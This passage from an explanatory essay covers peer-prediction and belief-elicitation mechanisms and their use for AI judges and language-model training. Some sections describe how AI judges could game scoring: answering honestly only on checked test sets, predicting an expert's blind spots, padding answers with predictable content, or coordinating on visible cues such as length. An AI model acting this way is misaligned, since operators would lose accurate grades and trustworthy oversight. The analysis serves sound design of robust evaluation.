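The 16% figure assumes that the operator keeps the prize when every report is completely wrong. A level-2 judge then does better by reporting 0%, which wins whenever the proof is sound, or 20% of the time. A level-3 judge goes back to reporting 100%, and no level above zero reports 80%.

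Ranking judges over many items weakens this incentive, because luck evens out, but a judge that expects to finish second can still gain by taking risks. Xu and colleagues mention a proposal to add random noise to the scores, which restores honesty but may give judges less reason to make an effort. An operator who runs a trial and keeps only the top-scoring judge creates the same kind of contest.

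### Explaining the score

People don't always respond to a proper scoring rule as theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, in which a more accurate report raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, this makes honesty the best choice even for people who dislike risk, but participants misreported more when they had information about the incentives. When they chose directly among the incentives, most didn't pick the theoretically best one.

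The working paper *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) reports error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most honest when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives. *Replication Report* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) found that these results held up in robustness checks.

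The false reports leaned toward the middle of the scale, possibly because of how the Brier score works. A judge that believes a proof is 80% likely to be flawed but reports 70% loses 0.05 points if the proof is flawed and gains 0.15 if it is sound. The gain is three times as large as the loss, but the loss is four times as likely. A judge that compares the two without weighting them by their probabilities will move toward 50%.

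Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found the same pattern with a different method of eliciting beliefs. People gave more false reports when they saw the incentives, although they spent just as long on the task. It is probably better to tell human judges that honest reporting gives the best expected score, and to show the formula only to those who ask.

These experiments all tested people. A language model may do the arithmetic better, but a formula in the prompt could also lead it to treat grading as a game. To check, the operator can have the same judge grade the same items with and without the formula and compare the results. Including the formula matters less if the operator trains the judge on the score, because training reinforces high-scoring reports whether or not the prompt describes the formula.

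### Designing for judges who reason a few steps

Economists have studied the wider problem of designing rules for level-k players. Crawford (2015) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that a new mechanism often has to work the first time it is used, before players can learn to play its equilibrium.

Gorelkina (2017), in *The expected externality mechanism in a level-k environment*, calculated exactly how far such players misreport under one well-known mechanism. In her example, n people choose the level of something they share, such as the budget for a park. Each person reports a preferred level, and the mechanism picks the average. It also pays each person for the effect that their report would be expected to have on the others if the others were honest. Honesty is an equilibrium, but suppose that level-0 players report at random and overshoot the average true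 preference by D. A level-k player whose true preference is θ then reports

θ + D × (−(n − 1)/n)^k

(Gorelkina's printed lemma gives D the opposite sign, which conflicts with her result that level-1 players compensate for the error they expect.) With five people and an overshoot of 10, level-1 players report 8 too low, level-2 players 6.4 too high and level-3 players about 5.1 too low. Deeper reasoning brings reports closer to the truth. In a group that mixes neighbouring levels, the errors partly cancel, so the average error is smaller.

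If level-0 players are honest, or their random reports follow the same distribution as true preferences, everyone above level 0 is honest too. Gorelkina also shows that a designer who knows the levels and the anchor can restore honesty by changing only the payments to level-1 players. The related Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do, so the designer doesn't need to know either, but the payments generally don't balance. An operator who pays for expert checks makes a similar trade, spending more to avoid estimating its judges' anchor and depth.

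The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium, because any equilibrium of another mechanism has an honest equivalent. According to Gorelkina, Crawford found that this principle fails for level-k players, since changing the mechanism can change what they believe about one another. For a grading panel, even redesigning the form might shift the anchor.

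### Where checks fail for AI judges

Spot checks keep a judge honest only on the items it thinks the operator might check. Suppose a panel needs checks on 15% of items, and the operator checks 20% but picks them all from a public test set that makes up a quarter of the workload. A judge that recognises the test set expects a check on 80% of those items and on none of the others. It can be honest on the test set and follow its peers everywhere else. The operator's accuracy figures will still look excellent because they come only from the checked items.

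The best protection is to collect all the reports first and then randomly choose which items to check. The operator therefore can't rely on a store of old answers and needs an expert who can mark any item.

Checking more items doesn't help if the expert makes predictable mistakes. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that a proof is flawed, but expects the expert to miss such a flaw half the time. The chance that the expert fails the proof is then only 40%, so "pass" has the higher expected score even if the operator checks every item. Predicting the expert has made the judge's report as wrong as predicting its peers could have. This problem becomes more likely as AI judges grade work that few experts can follow. Experts disagree about qualities such as helpfulness, so for these the operator may have no trusted verdict and can only compare the judges' reports with one another.

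## Scoring judges by the information their reports carry about other reports

When no expert can mark the items, an operator can pay judges for the *mutual information* between their reports instead of simply for agreeing. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about the other. Two judges who pass every essay always agree, but their mutual information is zero because each verdict was already certain. Mutual information is positive if learning that one judge failed an essay makes it more likely that the other failed it too. The operator therefore pays for agreement only where it goes beyond chance.

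### Why a distorted report can't earn more

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) bases a family of peer-prediction schemes on the *data processing inequality*, which states that altering a piece of information, without learning anything new, can't make it more informative about something else. Suppose a judge rolls a die each time its impression is a fail, and on some rolls reports a pass instead. Its reports can't reveal more about a peer's reports than its impressions do, because anyone who knew the impressions could roll a die too and get the same information.

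This argument holds however the peer chose its report. The peer may be honest, lenient, or reasoning ten levels deep, and the judge's real impression is at least as informative about that report as any garbled version of the impression. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy even though nobody knows the right answers, and a level-50 judge has no more reason to misreport than a level-1 judge. Kong and Schoenebeck also show that a judge who starts garbling can't raise anyone else's expected reward. Under the first candy table, by contrast, judges received the most when they all passed everything.

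The guarantee needs three assumptions, any of which can fail on a real panel. The items must be statistically alike, so that the operator can learn from the whole batch how two judges' reports are related. Each judge must apply the same rule to every item. Each judge must also form a single private impression of each item, with no more possible values than the report form offers.

The original schemes also needed a very large number of items. Mutual information estimated from a small batch is biased, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that honesty may then not be the best response.

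### The determinant method

Yuqing Kong later found a measure that an operator can estimate without bias from a handful of items. It starts from a table of how often two judges give each pair of reports. For two honest judges on the panel from the candy example, the probabilities are:

| | Peer reports "pass" | Peer reports "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reports "pass" | 0.265 | 0.185 |
| Judge reports "fail" | 0.185 | 0.365 |

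The *determinant* of this table is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the other two:

0.265 × 0.365 − 0.185 × 0.185 = 0.0625

For pass-or-fail reports, this is the difference between how often both judges pass an item and how often they would if their reports were unrelated. Each judge passes 45% of items, so two unrelated judges would both pass an item 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time. These two both pass it 26.5% of the time, so the difference is 0.265 − 0.2025 = 0.0625.

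Suppose one judge reports "pass" after 30% of its fail impressions. The top row of the table becomes 0.3205 and 0.2945, the bottom row becomes 0.1295 and 0.2555, and the determinant falls to 0.044, which is 70% of its old value. In general, garbling multiplies the determinant by the chance that the judge reports "pass" after a pass impression, minus the chance that it reports "pass" after a fail impression. This factor is 1 for an honest judge, and no reporting rule can take it above 1 or below −1. It does not depend on what the peer does.

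The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant. It is usually set to 16 times the square, which makes the highest possible payment 1. Honest judges on this panel expect 0.0625, which equals the determinant only by coincidence. A judge that reports 30% of its fails as passes, a fairly modest distortion, expects about half as much, 0.031.

The operator never sees the true probabilities, only counts. Kong's original version splits the items into two groups, computes the determinant of the counts in each, and multiplies the two. The payment then depends partly on which items landed in which group. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, removed this source of luck. If two judges both pass a items, both fail d items, and disagree in the two possible directions on b and c items, out of k in total, each earns

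16 × [ad(a − 1)(d − 1) + bc(b − 1)(c − 1) − 2abcd] / [k(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)]

The average payment is the same as in Kong's version, and provably no other unbiased formula using k items makes the payment less variable.

### How many items it takes

No payment rule of this kind can work with three items or fewer. Aznag and colleagues proved that the only measure an operator could estimate without bias from so few items always equals zero. With four or five pass-or-fail items, the determinant method is the only rule that works, apart from versions that scale its payments up or down. With six or more, other rules also work.

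Finer scales need more items. Aznag and colleagues report that Kong has since settled the general case, showing that with n possible grades, no rule works on fewer than 2n items and only the determinant method works on 2n or 2n + 1. A ten-point scale therefore needs at least 20 items. If two judges use scales with different numbers of grades, no rule with a fixed number of items works.

A short scale also makes it less likely that a judge will leave a grade unused. An unused grade leaves an empty row in the table, which makes the determinant zero, so the judge scores zero however informative its other grades are. If nobody gives a 1 on a ten-point scale, for example, every honest judge would score zero.

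Four items are enough to make the average payment right, but not to make any single payment meaningful. The formula gives these payments for a batch of four:

| Reports on four items | Payment | How often, if both judges are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared passes and two shared fails, or opposite verdicts on every item, two in each direction | 2.67 | 6% |
| One item in each cell of the table | −1.33 | 8% |
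| Anything else | 0 | 86% |

The last column applies the formula to the example panel. An honest judge loses points more often than it gains them, but comes out ahead on average. A judge who passes everything always scores zero. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* uses this guaranteed zero to show that whether honesty beats constant reporting depends on the judge's attitude to risk. A human judge who hates losing money might prefer to pass everything.

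Larger batches make the score steadier. An honest judge's score has a mean of 0.0625, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for 100 items and about 0.015 for 1,000. The judge that garbles 30% of its fails scores only 0.032 lower on average, so detecting the difference reliably from one pair's scores would take several hundred items.

Aznag and colleagues also designed rules that stop after a variable number of items. One of them needs only three items on average but can be manipulated. If each judge gives the same verdict on the second item as on the first, the operator keeps presenting items until the first judge gives that verdict again, and pays more the longer this takes. A judge who passed the first two items can therefore increase its payment by repeatedly failing the items that follow.

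### When honesty is only one of the best reports

Dominant truthfulness doesn't mean that honesty is always better than the alternatives, only that it is never worse. The difference shows up when the level-k calculation starts from the anchors used earlier:

| Level-0 anchor | Level 1, first candy table | Level 1, determinant method |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Honest, or every verdict swapped |
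| Coin flip | Always "pass" | Indifferent between all reports |
| Always "pass" | Always "pass" | Indifferent between all reports |
| Every verdict swapped | Every verdict swapped | Honest, or every verdict swapped |

If a judge's peers pass every essay or flip coins, the determinant is zero whatever the judge does. This improves on rewarding matches, because the judge no longer gains by doing the same. Honesty scores highest however many peers always pass, as long as some are honest, so it still does when 90% always pass and 10% are honest. But the honest 10% are the only source of reward, and a judge who believes that nobody else reads the essays has no reason to read them either. Kong and Schoenebeck guarantee a strict advantage for honesty only to a judge who believes that at least one peer is honest.

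Even then, honesty scores no higher than swapping every verdict. A judge that reports "fail" for every pass impression and "pass" for every fail changes the determinant from 0.0625 to −0.0625, which has the same square. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes, honesty can't always score strictly higher than an equilibrium in which everyone relabels their impressions. An operator with no outside knowledge can't tell which label stands for which impression.

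Swapping probably matters little in practice, because judges would have to coordinate a lot for no extra pay, and a few items with known answers would expose it. Kong and Schoenebeck call such equilibria unnatural and risky for the judges.

### Patterns across a batch

A judge who receives 20 essays at once may not judge each one separately. A teacher might avoid failing too many students in one sitting, for example. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that, under the determinant method, honesty remains a best response even for a judge who can look at the whole batch and choose all its reports together, provided the peers apply the same rule to every item.

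The guarantee fails if the other judges don't report honestly. In Frongillo's example, two judges assess four items and always form the same impression of any given item, with pass and fail impressions equally common. One judge ignores the items and reports "pass, fail, pass, fail". The other earns 1 point by copying this pattern and 0 on average by being honest. If both report the pattern, each earns 1 point every time, compared with an average of a quarter of a point when both are honest.

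The operator can block this particular trick by showing each judge the items in a different random order. Two judges who report the same pattern then give unrelated verdicts on any given item, and the pattern earns zero on average. With language models, the operator can also present each item in a separate conversation, so that a judge never sees the items together.

### Features that every judge can see

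Shuffling doesn't help when the pattern comes from a feature of the items. Suppose half the essays are long and half are short, length is unrelated to quality, and every judge can tell which are which. If all the judges pass the long essays and fail the short ones, the table has 0.5 in each of the two cells where the judges agree and 0 elsewhere. The determinant is 0.25, four times the honest value. Because the payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, each judge earns 1 instead of 0.0625, or 16 times as much.

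Judges can profit from reporting a feature that divides the items unevenly. If 80% of the essays are neatly laid out, judges who report neatness still earn more than six times the honest payment. On this panel, reporting any perfectly visible feature that appears in 7% to 93% of items pays better than honest grading.

This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. A judge who sees both quality and length has two impressions but can report only one. The inequality implies that garbling the chosen impression won't help, but it doesn't determine which one to choose. That depends on what the peers report, so the level-k anchor matters again. Judges at every higher level grade by whichever attribute level-0 judges use, whether quality or length.

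When a share s of peers report length and the rest are honest, reporting length earns s × 1 and honesty earns (1 − s) × 0.0625. Reporting length earns more once s exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Under the first candy table, that threshold is around 20%. The determinant method is therefore much safer than rewarding matches when some peers pass everything, but less safe when some peers follow a visible cue.

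Much of this fragility comes from comparing the judge with each peer separately and then squaring, which magnifies the few very strong relationships. If the operator instead draws a new random peer for each item and computes a single determinant, the judge starts to deviate only when about 18% of its peers base their reports on length.

The operator can also score long and short essays separately. Judges who go by length then pass everything in one group and fail everything in the other, so they earn zero in both, while honest judges still earn 0.0625. But this works only for shared cues that the operator has noticed and can measure, and each group needs enough items.

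Shared mistakes have a similar effect even when no judge reports strategically. If two copies of one model always formed the same impression, with the same accuracy as before, they would score 0.98 instead of 0.0625. A high score may therefore reflect the judges' similarity more than their accuracy.

### Impressions finer than the report

The remaining assumption fails in the earlier bell-curve example, where a judge who earned points for matching doubled the pass mark at each level of reasoning. The determinant method also makes the pass mark drift, but in the opposite direction.

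Under this method, a judge does best by passing an item whenever its peer is more likely than usual to pass it. Suppose the peers pass everything above a threshold t. With the same numbers as before, including a correlation of 0.5 between two judges' impressions, the judge's best threshold is about 0.27t. The table starts from a standard that only 8% of items meet.

| Level | Items passed, pay for matching | Items passed, determinant method |
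|---|---|---|
| 0 (announced standard) | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 2 | almost none | 46% |
| 3 | almost none | 49% |

Judges move towards an even split because a pass-or-fail report can carry the most information when half the essays pass. If the operator wants to know which essays are in the better half, the threshold doesn't move. But an operator who wants the best 8% will get a very different list than the one it wanted, even from judges who reason only one step ahead. The threshold moves more slowly when judges are more reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, each step multiplies it by about 0.63.

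### Training models on how well their answers predict others

Researchers have started to use these ideas with language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored models on free-form answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

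log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer doubles the probability of the first, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If it halves the probability, the score is −0.69.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers made it much less accurate. Then training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher score recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. This training also worked better than asking the expert model, or one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly.

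The method seems to work partly because the expert is small. Models that directly judged deceptive participants 5 to 20 times their size did worse than guessing, while the peer-prediction scores still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction.

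A stronger expert can make the scores a worse guide to correctness. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct judging by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. An operator would want to test the method on questions with known answers in the relevant subject before trusting it.

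If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is provably an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. Neither result establishes dominant truthfulness, so honesty may not be the best strategy for a participant that expects its peers to lie.

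Qiu and colleagues tested this by varying how many of four participants they instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, they also checked how a participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceivers out of four.

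That last comparison is close to what a level-1 participant would calculate. But the deceivers were following an instruction to mislead, and had no reason to work out which lie would best predict the other answers. The training was also a limited test, because it involved only choosing between answers the models had already written. A model that could keep trying new answers and seeing how they scored might find a shared style or format that makes answers easy to predict from one another.

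### Determinant payments for AI judges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied the determinant method to models that act as judges. One model answers questions, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each mark the answers as correct or incorrect. An algorithm then nudges each judge's probabilities towards the verdicts that would raise its payment, for ten rounds on batches of eight items. The judges' weights don't change. Their accuracy, in percent, rose on two sets of exam-style questions:

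| Judge | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.9 | 85.0 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 57.2 | 86.2 | 42.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 59.8 | 86.0 | 46.2 | 68.7 |

A majority vote of the adjusted judges reached 70.7% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative that Chen and colleagues tried. The gains were smaller on GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, where the vote reached 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

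These are useful gains in accuracy but weak evidence of honesty. In theory, an honest judge can't raise its expected score by changing its reports. Yet the weaker judges changed theirs a great deal, and all three ended up with nearly the same accuracy. Either their first reports didn't reflect what they believed, or the procedure moved them away from their own judgements and towards their peers'.

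The second explanation is plausible because the algorithm adjusts the probabilities for each item separately. A judge can therefore learn to pass one answer because its peers pass it, which breaks the assumption that it applies the same rule to every item. This helped when the peers were mostly right, but it could just as easily spread a mistake that most shared. Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent because the models run separately, but separate models often make the same mistakes.

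The judges never reasoned about their peers or the payment rule. The algorithm did all the adjusting, and the proof that it settles on honest reports assumes it starts near them. The experiment doesn't show what a judge would do if it read the rule and looked for a better report.

### Asking whether two responses share a source

Some methods need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) avoided this requirement by asking a model whether two responses come from the same source, as two summaries of one article do. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model classifies correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it classifies correctly, minus 1. A model that gets 90% of same-source pairs and 80% of different-source pairs right would score 0.7. The score estimates a lower bound on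 a form of mutual information based on *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

They compared about 30 ways of responding in each of ten tasks, including instructions to be faithful, to distort the content or to make little effort. In translation and summarisation, pairs of faithful responses outscored pairs with one problematic response 70% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same model was usually less reliable when they asked it which response was better, even when they gave it the source.

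Only one of the ten tasks, writing peer reviews of research papers, asked for a judgement of quality, and the figure there was just 54%. Two good reviewers can notice different things in a paper, so their reviews need not overlap as much as two good summaries of an article, which have to contain many of the same facts. The method's success with summaries is therefore weak evidence of how well it would score a panel of graders.

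Robertson and Koyejo also tried to fool the method with superficial changes to the responses, such as flipping the case of letters or inserting short codes derived from the context. In the one task they tested, summarising Reddit posts, the method still separated faithful from problematic responses 71% to 76% of the time. But all four changes raised the scores, and the inserted codes raised them most, by 0.11. The codes added nothing to the summaries, so this is a small, practical version of the problem with essay length.

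The changes were fixed in advance, so no model was searching for the one that would raise its score most. Robertson and Koyejo point out that a model could instead fill its response with details from the source, useful or not, because another response to the same source would probably contain them too. They didn't test this, and their proof doesn't cover it, but a judge that reasons about its peers would have good reason to try it.

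## Asking judges to predict the other judges separately

The grader of the neat but flawed proof believes that the proof is probably flawed but that a peer will probably pass it. If judges are rewarded for matching their peers, only the second belief affects its report. An operator could instead ask about each belief separately. The grader would answer "fail" when asked about the proof, and "90%" when asked what share of its peers will pass it. The second answer is a *second-order prediction*. A judge that predicts its peers well can earn points for those predictions without changing its verdict.

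The operator still has to score the verdict without knowing the right answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to do this. The best-known method that asks judges for a separate prediction is Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004). It rewards a judge for giving a verdict that is more common than the judges predicted, so even a rare verdict can score well.

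### How the serum scores a judge

Each judge gives a verdict and predicts what share of the panel will give each verdict. The verdict earns an *information score*:

log(actual share giving this verdict / average prediction of that share)

The average is a geometric mean, so low predictions pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. If 10% of judges fail a proof and the average prediction is 5%, each "fail" earns log 2, or 0.69.

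The judge's prediction receives a *prediction score*. For each verdict, the operator multiplies the actual share by log(predicted share / actual share), then adds the results. An exactly right prediction scores zero, the highest possible total. This is a proper scoring rule that uses the panel's verdicts in place of the truth.

A judge should expect its own verdict to be surprisingly common because peers with the other impression will predict a lower share for it. On the earlier pass-or-fail panel, a judge with a fail impression expects 66% of honest peers to share it. Peers with a pass impression will predict only 41%, so the judge expects the ordinary average of the predictions to be about 58%. It therefore expects "fail" to be more common than predicted. A judge with a pass impression expects the opposite.

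With a very large honest panel, the scores are:

| | Item is sound | Item is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "fail" | 30% | 80% |
| Average prediction for "fail" (geometric) | 47% | 60% |
| Score for "fail" | −0.46 | +0.28 |
| Share who say "pass" | 70% | 20% |
| Average prediction for "pass" (geometric) | 50% | 38% |
| Score for "pass" | +0.34 | −0.63 |

After a fail impression, the item has a 27% chance of being sound, so the judge expects +0.08 for "fail" and −0.37 for "pass". After a pass impression, it expects +0.12 for "pass" and −0.29 for "fail".

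### If the peers pass everything

Those figures assume honest peers. To predict what a strategic judge will do, an operator now needs an anchor with two parts, one for what the peers report and one for what they predict, because the score depends on both. The table gives the expected information scores for a judge with a fail impression. The last two rows assume a panel of 100 judges.

| Peers' verdicts | Peers' predictions | Score for "fail" | Score for "pass" |
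|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Assume an honest panel | +0.08 | −0.37 |
| Half always pass | Allow for the habit | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Half always pass | Assume an honest panel | −0.61 | +0.49 |
| All always pass | Assume an honest panel | −4.0 | +0.90 |
| All always pass | 99% "pass" | 0.00 | +0.01 |

In the second row, the habitual passers still look at the item and base their predictions on their impression of it. Their habit therefore lowers the actual and predicted shares of "fail" by the same factor, and "fail" still earns +0.08. This is true however many peers have the habit, as long as some are honest, so there is no tipping share.

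If the predictions don't account for the habit, the tipping share is about 13%, which is worse than the 21% under the first candy table. A rumour about lenient peers therefore does more damage if only one judge has heard it than if they all have.

In the last row, the score no longer depends on the item. A lone "fail" scores 0 on a panel of 100, but would score +1.6 on a panel of 20 and −2.3 on a panel of 1,000, whether or not the proof is flawed. A level-1 judge that starts from the fourth row passes everything and predicts that everyone else will too. A level-2 judge is then in nearly the same situation as in the last row, with almost no reward for passing and no reason to read the proof.

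### Small panels

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, analysed a version of the serum for small panels, in which a judge's own answers count towards the panel's totals. A judge that earned only the prediction score should therefore shift its prediction towards its own verdict, giving that verdict a weight of 1/G on a panel of G judges. With five judges, one that expects 66% of its peers to say "fail" would predict 73% if it said "fail" itself and 53% if it said "pass". The researchers proved that adding the information score cancels this distortion exactly, at any panel size, only if the two scores have equal weight. The judge's best prediction is then 66%, whichever verdict it gives.

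The cancellation protects the prediction but not the verdict. The proof that honest verdicts earn more holds only for large groups. On the three-judge pass-or-fail panel, a judge with a fail impression earns about 0.07 more by saying "pass", even if both peers are honest. Its own vote is a third of the total, and that vote gives a bigger boost to the verdict that fewer judges predicted. With five judges, the honest verdict earns 0.09 more, compared with 0.45 on a very large panel.

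### Telling people that honesty pays

A basic problem with most tests of the serum on people is that the experimenters didn't explain the serum to participants. Lehmann points out that they usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn the most. He calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work equally well without a scoring rule.

The best-known example is a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, who asked more than 2,000 American psychologists about ten questionable research practices. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the Bayesian truth serum. In that group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the control group. For most of the other practices, the difference was small.

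Lehmann objects that the survey also asked how many of the psychologists who had used a practice would admit it. This question presupposes that some respondents will lie, but under the Bayesian truth serum, honesty is a best response only if the other respondents are honest.

Second-order predictions can also reveal that people are hiding something in their reports. In *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (2021), 31% of participants admitted to gift authorship, which means crediting someone who hasn't earned it. Participants expected only 42% of colleagues who did this to admit it. Dividing 31% by 42% gives a prevalence of about 73%, yet the same participants guessed that 40% of their colleagues did it. The size of the correction depends on guesses about other people's honesty.

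Where researchers could compare answers with real behaviour, the promise that honesty pays often brought the answers closer to that behaviour. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) that Lehmann describes, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the promise, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect in votes on donating to a public good. Support was 40% with real money and 81% in a hypothetical vote, which fell to 66% with the promise.

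Only a few experiments give much evidence about the serum itself. In one, Weaver and Prelec left out the promise and showed people their serum scores after each question about which names they recognised. People gradually claimed to recognise fewer invented names, which suggests they were learning from the scores. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, report that the serum made people more honest about coin flips and dice rolls when reporting heads or high numbers earned them extra pay. But according to Lehmann, nearly all of the improvement came from the promise, and showing people their scores added little.

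Lehmann concludes that operators shouldn't use these methods yet, because most are too complicated to explain to participants and the evidence is limited. An AI judge might also respond to just a promise in the prompt, but an operator who tests only the promise will learn nothing about the scoring rule.

### Training a model with the serum

A training procedure can apply the serum without anyone having to understand it. Mytsyk and colleagues did this in August 2026 to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt whatever view the user has stated. They gave SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, true-or-false questions with a user's opinion attached. For each question, they sampled 64 responses and treated them as the panel. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They then trained the model to make responses with higher serum scores more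 likely, without using the correct answers.

Training with the serum reduced how often adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer, from 23% of test questions to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points, within the noise. Training the same model on correct answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 5%, so the serum provided most of the benefit of training on correct answers. A simpler method that fine-tunes on labelled examples did slightly better, reaching 1% with about an eightieth of the compute.

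The result mostly didn't replicate in other models. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B showed no significant improvement on this test. Phi-3 improved significantly only when the prompt asked for a prediction, and the researchers had to choose a version by hand because later ones gave the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. All five models held their positions for longer in conversations with repeated pushback, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each experiment was a single run with one random seed.

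It is also unclear why the training worked. With the information score alone, SmolLM3 collapsed onto a single answer. The theory predicts this, because nothing then keeps the predictions in line with the verdicts, and more verdicts can side with the user than were predicted. But training with the prediction score alone reduced changed answers by 14 points, even though that score isn't supposed to depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested guesses about the cause.

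They also tried a scoring rule that gives a larger reward for matching on a rarer answer, and it worked about as well as the serum. A variant with a stronger guarantee for small groups didn't help, and the rate of changed answers rose by 11 points. They suspect that the extra reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy, but acknowledge that the variant could have failed because its scores were noisier.

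Honest reporting has the higher expected score only on average over many questions. If 90% of the model's honest responses would agree with the user and the predictions are close to 50%, siding with the user scores 0.59, while honest reporting averages 0.37. If only 10% would agree, siding with the user scores −1.61 and honest reporting still averages 0.37.

Unlike the majority-vote reward that led a model to answer 0 to everything, the serum gives no points to a group whose members all give the same answer and predict it with full confidence. But it doesn't push the group away from that answer either, so a model that has collapsed to one answer will stay there. All 64 responses come from one model, so an "honest" response is one that matches what that model believes, and the reward preserves the mistake if that belief is wrong.

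### Paying only for a forecast of another group

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, drops the question about the item and rewards judges only for predicting their peers. The operator divides the judges into two groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast comes to the other's. The hope is that judges can best predict what a competent group will say by estimating the truth.

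When judges are scored against another group's reports, their incentive to report honestly depends on what that group knows. Suppose judges on the pass-or-fail panel report the chance that an item is sound, and the operator scores each judge against the other group's average. An honest judge reports 27% after a fail impression and 78% after a pass impression. The average of a large honest group is then 63% on sound items and 37% on flawed ones. A level-1 judge with a fail impression expects an average of 0.27 × 63% + 0.73 × 37%, or 44%, and reports that instead of 27%.

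| Level | Report after a fail impression | Report after a pass impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 27% | 78% |
| 1 | 44% | 57% |
| 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

By level 3, the reports contain almost no information about the item. But if the members of a large reference group discuss their evidence before answering, the group's forecast will be close to 100% on sound items and close to 0% on flawed ones. The judge's best forecast of the group's answer is then 27%, which is also the judge's real belief about the item. A forecast of peers is an honest estimate of the truth when the peers know so much that the judge's own evidence would add nothing to theirs.

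Karger and colleagues' main experiment, as Lehmann describes it, was close to this favourable case. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to receive flat pay, pay based on a proper score against the outcome, or pay based on how well they predicted what a team of "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) would say. Both incentives produced more accurate forecasts than flat pay, with no significant difference between them, and the two incentive groups spent about the same time on the questions.

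But the superforecasters earned their own rewards for predicting real outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what others would say. The experiment therefore shows that people will try to predict experts, but not that two groups stay honest when each predicts the other. In a second study, two experienced teams did predict each other's estimates of how policies affected Covid-19 deaths. Their estimates were similar, but nobody can check them against the truth.

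Lehmann also cites Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who scored forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts. This improved accuracy over flat pay by about as much as the Brier score did. But he worries that experts paid this way will keep rare knowledge to themselves. He gives the example of a game that pays players for labelling an image with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the difference.

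### Letting the last judge stand in for the truth

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a procedure that scores judges against a better-informed forecaster. Judges arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own probability. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the session ends. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and a logarithmic score determines how many points each earlier judge earns for moving the forecast closer to it. The last few judges get a flat fee instead, because too little evidence arrives after them.

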